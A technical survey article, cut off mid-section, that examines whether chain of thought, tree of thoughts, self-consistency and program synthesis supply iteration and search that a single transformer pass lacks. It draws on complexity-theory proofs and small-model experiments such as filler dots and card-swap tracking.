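# Chain of thought, tree of thoughts and program search as substitutes for iteration and search inside language models

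## What one pass through a model lacks, and what is added from outside

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Since 2021 researchers have argued that a system of this design cannot, by itself, repeat a step until a calculation is finished, or try an approach, see that it fails and go back. They have also devised ways to supply what they took to be missing, such as having the model write out its working before it answers, or having an ordinary computer program call the model many times and sort through the replies. Chain of thought, tree of thoughts and program search are the best known of these methods. People still disagree about how much the methods add, and about whether the model already had the abilities they are meant to supply.

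### From a text to its next token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first turns every token of its input into a list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring information to each position from the earlier tokens that matter to it, and a feedforward network then reworks the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the list at the final position gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

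Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the whole procedure in a line. Let f be the function that takes a text to its next token, and let the dot mean "append". Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

The function f has a fixed number of layers and never changes. Only k grows, the number of tokens written so far.

A forward pass does a lot of arithmetic, and more for a longer text because attention compares positions with one another, but it does most of this in parallel. Its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the previous result, depends on the number of layers and not on the question. Transformers were deliberately designed this way because parallel work makes training fast. The design limits them when the first token they output has to be the answer. Transformers used in that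 way are "quite weak", Merrill told Quanta Magazine for *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, never back down. Suppose a model with 92 layers works out an intermediate result in layer 60. Later positions can read that result only from layer 61 upwards, which leaves 32 layers in which to use it. To get it back to the first layer, the model has to write it out as a token. Written tokens are a transformer's only route from later layers to earlier ones, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The numbers inside the network do persist from one pass to the next, but the text determines them completely, so running the same text again would reproduce them. The written tokens are therefore in effect the only state a model carries forward, and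 its only means of changing course. Researchers have tried designs that loop the internal numbers back without writing anything, which Korbak and colleagues treat as an exception.

### Iteration and search

Iteration means repeating a step on its own result. Long addition is a simple case. To add 29 and 57, take 9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which gives 86. The second step needs the carry from the first, and two 20-digit numbers need twenty such steps. (Addition happens to have parallel shortcuts. Plenty of iterative tasks have none that anyone knows of.)

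Search means trying alternatives, judging them and going back when one fails. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a natural opening is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Those numbers cannot make 24, so the player has to recognize the dead end, return to the original four numbers and start again with 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Beyond what iteration needs, search requires a record of the position to return to and a way to tell a dead end from a promising line before playing it out in full.

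### How the claim took shape

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues started from the observation that large models could write a short Python program that solved a task, yet often failed to predict what such a program would output. They attributed this at least partly to the single forward pass. Because the pass has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation, a model cannot adjust its computation to the difficulty of the problem before answering.

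In 2023 the criticism extended from calculation to planning. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al.) reported that, in early experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 failed at some tasks in arithmetic, summarization, and writing poems and stories. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites it as one source of the informal view that people imagine a plan and backtrack in their heads before they act, while nothing in the backbone of a language model explicitly does so.

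*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made the view more exact. It argued that models choose one token at a time, from left to right, and that this hurts when an early choice determines what can come later. It found that existing methods did not explore different continuations within a line of thought, and did no planning, lookahead or backtracking over the whole problem. It compared them with the account of human problem solving that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and colleagues had developed from the 1950s on, in which people search through a tree of partial solutions and use rules of thumb to judge which branch looks best.

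Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in slides for a Harvard talk that language models "can't plan their answer". He explained why in an interview that month, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that a model spends the same amount of computation on each token, so the total is the size of the network, "36 layers or 92 layers or whatever", times the number of tokens. He said this holds whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, whereas a person spends longer on a hard problem. He proposed a different kind of system that would improve an abstract representation of its answer step by step before turning it into words.

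This argument has a gap. If computation is proportional to the number of tokens, as LeCun says, then a model that writes more on harder questions also computes more on them, which is roughly what he said it could not do. His partial reply was that generating many texts and selecting the best is "incredibly wasteful" compared with adjusting a representation directly. He may well be right, but his objection is about efficiency and doesn't show that the model isn't searching.

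The same slides also contained an argument about errors. If every token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate, more than 86% of 200-token answers will contain a mistake. They accept the calculation but not the conclusion usually drawn from it. The argument assumes that the model predicts each step well and fails only in carrying out the plan, so a wrapper that checks each step and backtracks could recover the plan. They worry instead that on some tasks training never produces a good predictor of the next step, which leaves no plan in the model for a wrapper to recover.

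In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles called ARC and suggested treating it as, among other things, a test of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. The number of possible programs grows explosively with their length, so Chollet proposed using a neural network to guide the search. He set out this idea in detail in a 2020 talk, according to the history in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024), he described language models as stores of millions of small programs, which they fetch and apply. He argued that they had long lacked the ability to recombine those programs into a new one for a new task. This is a different deficit from the one LeCun described, and more computation per question would fix it only if the computation went into trying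 combinations.

### What each method is meant to supply

A scaffold is any prompting scheme or program placed around a model without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The main kinds are meant to fill different gaps.

The scratchpad and the chain of thought supply iteration. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the carries of long addition, line by line, before giving the sum. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 before adding 5 + 6 = 11. Each written step adds forward passes and puts an intermediate result where the bottom layer can read it. The intermediate result seems to matter more. When Wei and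 colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, though those models had not been trained to use dots. The final answer still comes out of a single pass, so any long serial computation must already be in the chain, which *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves as a theorem. Such proofs support using written steps to make up for shallow depth, but they don't show that chain of thought is a form of search. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls it linear and non-backtracking because the model commits to each step as it writes it. That is a fair description of the prompted models of 2022, but it is less clearly a limit of the mechanism, since a model can write that its last three lines were wrong and start over.

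Self-consistency adds alternative chains of thought and a vote to choose among their answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model answer the same question 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With Google's PaLM, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. This is a limited form of search, because no chain uses the results of another or returns to an earlier step to try a different option. If most chains make the same mistake at the start, the vote selects the wrong answer that follows from it. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it does not suit essays.

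In tree of thoughts, a program supplies the rest of search. It prompts the model for several possible next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising each one looks, keeps the best, and can return to an earlier branch. Sharon describes an outside search agent that stores the tree and decides where to go next, calling the model at particular points as a "stateless component". The program therefore handles memory and backtracking, but it still relies on the model's judgement, and if the model cannot recognize a dead end, the program will prune the wrong branches.

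Program synthesis can supply both iteration and search. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, the model reads a word problem and writes a program, and a Python interpreter runs it. The interpreter handles the iteration, and can repeat a loop a million times as reliably as ten. The model no longer has to predict what its code will do, so the oddity that Nye and colleagues began with stops mattering. Search enters when the model writes many candidate programs and each is run against known examples. The examples then act as a verifier, meaning anything that checks a proposed step or answer. This verifier is useful because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment, since running a program shows whether it reproduces an example.

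A refinement loop starts from a complete attempt. In Madaan and colleagues' *Self-Refine* (2023), one model uses three prompts to draft an answer, criticize it, and rewrite it in response, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Sharon calls this family of methods iterative repair, in contrast to tree search, which builds a solution piece by piece. The loop adds iteration over whole drafts and a way to undo early mistakes, which a single left-to-right pass over the answer lacks. How much it can repair depends on the check. Failed program tests give the model new information, whereas its own criticism may repeat the original error.

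### The methods move into training

The models in these experiments had been trained mainly to continue text, so they needed a prompt to get them to write out the steps. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Korbak and colleagues describe this training as rewarding the final answer, with the chain free to take whatever form helps reach it. In one call, such a model can make several attempts, check them and change its approach, which previously required an external program. Chollet thought that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had overcome the inability to recombine knowledge. He speculated that it did so by searching over possible chains of thought.

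This splits the old claim into one about the single pass and one about the model. A reasoning model built on the transformer still computes each token in one forward pass of fixed depth, so what Nye and colleagues observed about the pass still applies. What the *model* can do is a separate question if the word covers everything it writes before its answer. The 2023 and 2024 verdicts on what language models cannot do mostly concerned systems without this training and are now of historical interest.

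### The ARC puzzle

Much of the later argument uses Chollet's puzzles. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide the red shape towards the blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the output grid, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Only an exact match counts. The original rules allowed three attempts per test grid and told the solver only whether each attempt was right or wrong.

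Chollet wanted to measure how well a solver copes with novelty, so every puzzle has its own rule and the private puzzles stay hidden from developers. The format also suits the methods above unusually well, because each puzzle's example pairs can serve as a verifier. A solver can guess a rule, write it as a program, run it on the pairs and discard it if it gets one wrong. This check is imperfect, since a wrong rule can fit three pairs by luck.

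### Two questions

If a scaffold makes up for the limit of a single pass, its gains should be largest on problems that need many dependent steps or backtracking. The gains should also remain at matched compute, when the plain model can use as many tokens, calls or dollars as the scaffold. Otherwise, they may come mostly from extra attempts rather than from the tree or loop.

The other is whether the gain is new capability or elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability its weights already support. Wei and colleagues describe it as elicitation in their title, which says that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits" reasoning. Bachmann and Nagarajan's wrapper would also be elicitation, since it recovers a plan the model has already learned. A model with a Python interpreter is harder to classify, because the interpreter lets it carry out calculations it would get wrong alone, but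 the model still has to know what program to write.

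## Proofs about what written steps add

Theorists have compared transformers with the standard complexity classes, which group problems by the time, memory or circuitry they need as the input grows. Their results support the claim that a single pass is too shallow for some problems, provided one large assumption holds. The results also show how many tokens a model has to write to overcome this limit.

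### A transformer as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it is the number of steps that must happen in order.

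Because one circuit handles inputs of only one length, theorists study families of circuits, one for each length n, and how they grow with n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a family built from these four gates can solve if its depth stays constant as n grows and its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. AND, OR and majority gates may take any number of inputs. The class without majority gates is called AC⁰ and is provably smaller.

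A transformer that answers in one pass falls inside TC⁰. The usual proof, outlined by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) in the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits together. Attention is the part that needs majority gates, because it averages over up to n positions. Each layer adds a fixed amount of depth and the number of layers doesn't change with the input, so the total depth is constant. The proof allows the network's numbers to have about log n bits, enough to record a position in the text. With a constant number of bits, the single pass falls inside AC⁰, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. It then cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones.

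These containments do not depend on any unproven conjecture. But TC⁰ contains more than the phrase "constant depth" suggests. It includes multiplying two n-digit numbers, for example, so a single pass may be able to solve a problem that people solve in many steps.

### Five cards and n swaps

Five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and the task is to give their final order after a list of n swaps, each of two positions. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, swapping 2 and 5 then gives B E C D A, and swapping 1 and 3 gives C E B D A. Only 120 orders exist, so the task takes hardly any memory. It is hard because every swap acts on the result of the one before.

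A parallel machine can still save time by combining the swaps in pairs. Swaps 1 and 2 together make one rearrangement of the cards, swaps 3 and 4 make another, and so on, so each round halves the list. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Problems that can be solved by circuits of this kind, with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n, form the class NC¹. A fixed-depth transformer has the same number of layers whether n is a thousand or a million, so it would need a method that works in constant depth. Such methods exist for addition, but nobody has found one for tracking the order of five cards.

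There is a good reason to doubt that anyone will. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a question about the final order of five cards. If a single pass could track the cards for every n, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, though nobody has proved it. This is the large assumption behind most statements that a transformer "cannot" do something in one pass. (Li and colleagues let each move be any rearrangement of the cards, not just a swap. Four swaps are enough to make any rearrangement, so the change doesn't affect the difficulty.)

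If the model writes down the order after each swap, it can compute the kth order from the previous one, which is the newest token in its input, and the kth swap, which it has to find in the list. It combines them by looking up the result in a table of 120 orders and 10 possible swaps. The network repeats this shallow computation n times, so it has the answer after n tokens. Li and colleagues describe writing a result back into the input as resetting the result's depth to zero.

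Most of the proof shows how the model can find the kth swap. Merrill and Sabharwal have the model use attention to count the tokens it has written. Attention produces averages, so the count comes out as a fraction such as 1/k, with a denominator that differs from position to position. They use layer normalization, a standard rescaling step in transformers, to turn these fractions into vectors that match perfectly only if the counts are equal. An attention head can then pick out the swap with the right index.

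### What a longer chain buys

The same method extends from card orders to a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step, so t tokens simulate t steps. To read the current symbol on the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to locate the machine's head, then finds the latest token that records a write at that spot. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t in roughly n² + t² operations. Merrill and Sabharwal combine the two bounds into a hierarchy, to which Li and colleagues added a tighter result for very short chains.

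| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Multiplying two n-digit numbers |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No problem known to benefit |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, and whatever else a Turing machine does in about n steps | The five cards |
| About n² | Also whatever a Turing machine does in about n² steps | Whether a one-way road network has a route from one town to another |
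| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Working out what follows from a set of if-then rules |

The row for log n is the odd one, because chains of that length seem to add nothing. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20. Twenty yes-or-no tokens can form only about a million different chains, and a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. The same argument holds for a larger vocabulary, though the numbers change. So a chain must grow faster than log n to get a transformer out of TC⁰.

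With a polynomial number of written steps, transformers can solve every problem in P and no others. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this using a single transformer for all input lengths. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each length and get the slightly larger class P/poly. In their construction, each token computes one gate of a circuit.

The positive half of the hierarchy assumes some unusual components, including attention heads that split their weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignore the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. This difference matters less now because a 2026 proof, listed by Kolaitis and Sengupta, shows that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed.

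Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a result closer to ordinary prompting than one about a Turing machine's log. One of their tasks is to evaluate an expression such as (7 + 5) ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7), using whole numbers modulo a fixed prime, which keeps them small. Unless TC⁰ = NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the value directly for expressions of every length. But a transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the expression can do it by rewriting the expression one operation at a time. It writes 12 ÷ (6 + 4 × 3 − 2 × 7), then 12 ÷ (6 + 12 − 2 × 7), and so on down to 3. Each step copies out the rest of the expression, so an expression of n symbols takes on the order of n² tokens.

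Feng and colleagues proved similar results for systems of linear equations and for dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones, computing each entry from earlier entries. They call the gain "effective depth". The network still has five layers, but the depth of the computation that runs through the written tokens grows with the length of the chain.

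### Backtracking is possible, but exponential trees stay exponential

For the road-network example in the table, Merrill and Sabharwal have in mind depth-first search, which follows a road to a dead end, returns to the last junction and tries another way. A transformer that reads its own output can therefore backtrack, even though it writes from left to right.

That search is feasible because a network of n towns has only n places to visit. Many puzzles have far more possibilities to search. A puzzle made of 100 yes-or-no choices and a list of constraints on them has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, or about 10³⁰, although checking any one of them is quick. The class NP contains the problems whose answers can be checked in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving the hardest of them. A chain of polynomial length solves exactly the problems in P, so it could solve everything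 in NP only if P = NP. A model can still search the tree of choices branch by branch in writing, but in the worst case the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Few experts expect P to equal NP, but the question remains open. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had considered a preliminary step toward it since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

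An outside program faces the same limit, which discussions of tree of thoughts tend to omit. A program that makes a polynomial number of calls to a transformer is a polynomial-time procedure, so it has no fast way to search an exponentially large tree either. Good judgement about which branches to drop makes such a search feasible. If the program relies on the model for that judgement, complexity theory gives no reason to expect it to do better than a model that makes the same judgements within one long chain. A program with its own check, such as a set of tests to run, has an additional source of information. These limits concern the hardest instances, and a puzzle designed for people may have a short path to a solution that a decent heuristic can find.

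### How short a chain can be

Tracking the cards with n written orders is a natural method, and Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that no other notation can do this with far fewer tokens. Their proof applies to transformers whose attention heads each look at exactly one position.

Their simplest case is parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of ones. They show that fixing some of the bits in advance can limit what every attention head picks up, so that each number inside the network depends on only a few of the bits still free. If the chain is short compared with the input, fixing a few more bits determines every written token and the answer, while most of the string remains free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so a short chain must sometimes give the wrong answer.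 The length of a correct chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The same bound holds for multiplying numbers, finding a median and finding a route through a network. For problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, the transformer needs either no chain or one at least proportional to the length of the input. The card problem needs a chain, so writing n orders is about as short as the chain can get.

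This proof doesn't assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but it does assume that each head attends to a single position. Real heads can spread their attention, and a transformer with soft attention can in principle compute parity in one pass. In practice, trained models struggle to find that solution for long strings. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with part of the chain left out, the models succeeded only if the chain kept roughly every third running total or more, which is close to the bound. This supports using the bound as a guide to real models, even though the theorem covers only idealized ones.

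### One long chain against many short ones

Self-consistency samples many chains in parallel and takes a vote on their answers. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) determine whether these parallel samples can replace a longer chain for one family of problems. They give the model a network in two disconnected halves, a starting point, and two candidate destinations, one in each half. The model has to say which destination can be reached from the starting point.

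Their first theorem compares one chain of polynomial length with a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length. The long chain can solve every instance by exploring the network, while the vote does hardly better than chance, assuming that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. This is because each short chain is a TC⁰ computation and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still in TC⁰.

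Chains of constant length are an extreme case. For longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model of the computation, in which a chain can look up the neighbours only of points it has already reached. They build a route with d junctions in a row. Two paths join each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter. A chain with just enough lookups for the shortest route has to guess right at every junction. With 20 junctions, its chance of doing so is about one in a million, and if it fails it can only guess at random between the two possible destinations. Among a million such chains, about one would find the route, and the random guesses of the rest would outweigh its answer in a vote. A chain's chance of finding the route remains exponentially small until its lookup budget nears one and a half times the length of the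 shortest route, while a single chain with slightly more than twice that length almost always succeeds.

Shortening a chain modestly can therefore require exponentially more samples. It is unclear how far this applies to other problems, because the graphs were designed to show the effect and Mirtaheri and colleagues offer only informal arguments that a transformer's chain behaves like their lookup model. They did find the same trade-off when they ran a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on these graphs. Attention takes more compute for each new token as the text grows, so 10,000 tokens in one chain take more compute than 10,000 tokens spread over twenty chains. Comparing at equal token counts rather than equal compute therefore favors the long chain.

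These theorems cover only independent chains, so they don't apply to tree of thoughts, where a dead end on one branch can influence the rest of the search.

### Looping the layers instead of writing

A looped transformer repeats computation without writing tokens, by feeding the output of its last layer back into its first and running the same layers again. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares this with chain of thought by treating a computation as a network of operations, each linked to the ones whose results it uses. Chain of thought writes one result at a time, so it needs about as many steps as there are operations. A looped transformer updates every position at once, so it needs only as many loops as there are operations in the longest sequence where each depends on the one before.

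Combining a thousand card swaps pair by pair takes 999 operations but only ten rounds, so a looped transformer could do it with a number of loops proportional to ten, compared with roughly a thousand written tokens for a chain of thought. Xu and Sato also prove that, for equal numbers of loops and tokens of the order of log n or a fixed power of it, looping solves strictly more problems, given conjectures similar to TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. However, the looped transformer has less working memory, because it has to fit everything it needs at any moment into the positions of the original input, while a chain gains a new token of memory at every step.

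Sampled chains do better at drawing a fair random sample from a very large set of valid answers, or estimating how many there are. One such task is to pick at random from all the ways to match workers to jobs they can do. Choosing a job for the first worker leaves a smaller problem of the same type, so a chain can build the answer one random choice at a time. Xu and Sato's looped transformer always gives the same output for the same input. The chain's advantage seems to come from its random choices rather than from writing out steps, and a looped network supplied with random numbers might have it too.

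Looping complicates the claim that a model needs its iteration supplied from outside. It provides the extra serial depth inside the network, at least in theory, and researchers have since trained looped and recursive models that use this depth.

### At the size of real models

Every result so far describes what happens as n grows without limit, so none rules out a particular model tracking the cards through a particular thousand swaps in one pass. If each round of pairing took two layers, a model with 92 layers could complete 46 rounds, enough for about 70 trillion swaps. Training might still never produce such a network.

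The one proof about ordinary multi-layer transformers that avoids conjectures altogether has the same trouble in an extreme form. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a task in which the prompt contains L lookup tables and a final query. The query and an initial value select an entry in one table, that entry helps select one in the next, and so on through all L. The tables come in reverse order of use, so the part of the text that a model needs last comes first. Tokens can't look ahead, which means that those early tokens have no way of knowing which of their entries will matter. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between players who hold different stretches of the text, and show that after L rounds the player with the query still lacks the information to answer. A transformer with L layers fails whenever

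H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough to solve the task with a small network. So is a chain of L written steps, even for a transformer with a single layer. This is a proven advantage for chain of thought, with no "unless".

But the condition is very hard to meet. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved the inequality for the shortest prompt at which the theorem applies to an actual model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left-hand side is 57,344 and the prompt would need about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which has 64 layers, it would need about 10^(10^77.8). Benchmark prompts run from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush therefore uses the theorem only as motivation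 for measuring how accuracy changes with serial depth at normal lengths. The proof identifies a mechanism that could cause failures but does not establish that it causes the ones people see, so the argument for real models has to rest on such measurements.

### From expressible to learnable

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that although suitable weights exist for their constructions, training may not find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) made that warning precise by studying what a transformer can learn from chains up to some length and still do correctly with longer ones. They use C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting. Earlier work had shown that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and experiments with trained transformers had mostly matched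 this result.

Their negative theorem is that, with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, any problem whose chain of thought fits in C-RASP is already in TC⁰. Written steps still expand the set of problems a model can solve, in the sense of the earlier proofs, but the model isn't guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs on any of the added problems. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, tracking the order of the cards is one of those problems. A model that has learned to write the order after each of 30 swaps is not guaranteed to handle a longer list, even though it applies the same rule at every step.

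Finding the kth swap in a long list is difficult because the same few swaps recur, so the model has to locate it by position rather than by content. Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built network does this with exact arithmetic on positions, which trained models don't reliably learn. A second difficulty is retrieving the latest version of a value that has changed several times.

Kraus and colleagues address both problems. They put a unique marker, called a signpost, beside every item in the input and repeat it in the chain. The step for item 17 then carries marker 17, and the model can find the item by matching markers instead of working out positions. To track changing values, they have the chain log each change with the old value and the new one. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the log is 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now hold 1, and the model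 can work this out by counting, without knowing which entry came last. They prove that, with both devices, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, using a chain proportional to the machine's running time. The number of markers has to grow with the problem, but because real context windows are finite, a finite vocabulary with about half as many markers as the window has tokens would be enough.

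They tested this on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on the longer strings, while logging changes worked up to double the training length. On the five-card problem, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved the results further. Using numbers as signposts in a prompt also generally raised the accuracy of three existing models (the largest was Llama-3.3-70B), with bigger gains on longer inputs.

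The negative theorem describes an idealized learner, and it implies failure at some longer lengths, not necessarily at the very next one. Feng and colleagues had found that their trained models handled somewhat longer inputs than those in training. The prompting tests also used models without training in long reasoning. Still, the theorem makes short calls look like the strongest argument for an outside program, since a long enough chain can already supply iteration in principle. The program can store the current card order and give the model one swap at a time, so the calls don't grow longer and the model never has to find its place in a long list.

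## Small models trained from scratch

We need experiments to find out whether ordinary training produces the weights that the proofs describe. The cleanest experiments train small transformers from random weights on a single artificial task. Experimenters generate the puzzles with their own program, so they know how many dependent steps each one takes, can make as many as training needs, and can keep the test puzzles out of the training set. They can also train two models that differ in only one respect, such as whether the training data included written steps.

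Results from these controlled experiments are hard to apply to the leading language models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Most of the small models are trained on only one task. A large model may already have learned something like search from the text and code in its training data, so a small model's failure to learn search from scratch is weak evidence about the large one. A small model's success is also hard to generalize, because it was trained on millions of clean examples of one skill and ordinary text may contain few. These experiments are better at showing that a transformer can learn a skill at all, and at identifying which part of the setup made the difference.

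### Written steps, or just more tokens?

Li and colleagues followed their proofs with experiments on four tasks. One was adding a list of numbers modulo 7, which a shallow circuit can do. The other three seem to require sequential steps: tracking five cards, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and computing the output of a randomly wired Boolean circuit. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers in the networks, which were 512 numbers wide with eight attention heads. Each network trained for a million rounds, with 64 new examples per round.

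Some models learned to give the answer at once, and others to write every intermediate result first. Writing the intermediate results adds serial depth, but it also supplies many more correct labels during training, which might help by itself. To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the running result at each position of the input without being able to read those predictions back, which gave these models the extra labels but not the extra serial depth.

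On the five-card task, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, even with the extra labels. With a chain, shallow networks learned the task. The chain also beat both alternatives on the Boolean circuits and on repeated squaring, where one layer was enough. Its advantage was largest in networks with few layers. On addition modulo 7, however, shallow models with the extra labels did well up to moderate lengths, and the chain helped most on long inputs. These results roughly match the theory's predictions.

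Li and colleagues' comparison shows that reading results back matters, but a chain also gives the model more tokens, and so more forward passes, before it has to answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) separated these two effects by replacing the chain with a row of dots. In the paper's main task, the model gets a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and has to say whether any three items add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

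The model was a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, and each item in the lists had three digits. With six items, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve, it scored 100% after a row of dots and 66% without them, close to guessing, even though the models without dots had trained for five times as many passes through the data.

The dots contain no information, but each one gives the network another position to compute at. In the method Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot's position adds one pair of items in one layer and tests for a third item that completes the sum in the next. The final token then checks whether any position found a match. No dot's computation depends on another's result, so they can all run in parallel. To test whether the computation at the dots was relevant to the task, they froze the trained network and retrained only its last attention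 layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

Dots therefore make a pass wider but not deeper. Even a polynomial number of them leaves a transformer inside TC⁰, so they should not help with long lists of card swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The content of written steps matters in a serial calculation, which needs its results written down, but a parallel calculation may need only the extra tokens.

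Filler tokens such as dots can also help when information arrives late. Pfau and colleagues had a model count the pairs that sum to zero in a list whose digits had all been shifted, and revealed the shift only at the end. The positions holding the list came before the shift, so they could not use it. Repeating the list afterwards as filler added positions that could. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with this filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a real chain of thought.

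Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on rows of dots reached about 71% on lists of fourteen items, the same as with no dots. Adding written chains whose steps depended on one another failed in eight of nine runs. Training worked when the chains split the problem into separate pair sums, each of which can be computed at a dot. People's written reasoning usually builds on earlier steps, so ordinary text seems poorly suited to training this skill. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did not benefit from filler, although *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found modest gains in larger open models.

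### Learning to search in one pass

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gave small transformers a network of one-way links, a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a route to the goal. It measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead the model has to search to tell the right branch from a wrong one.

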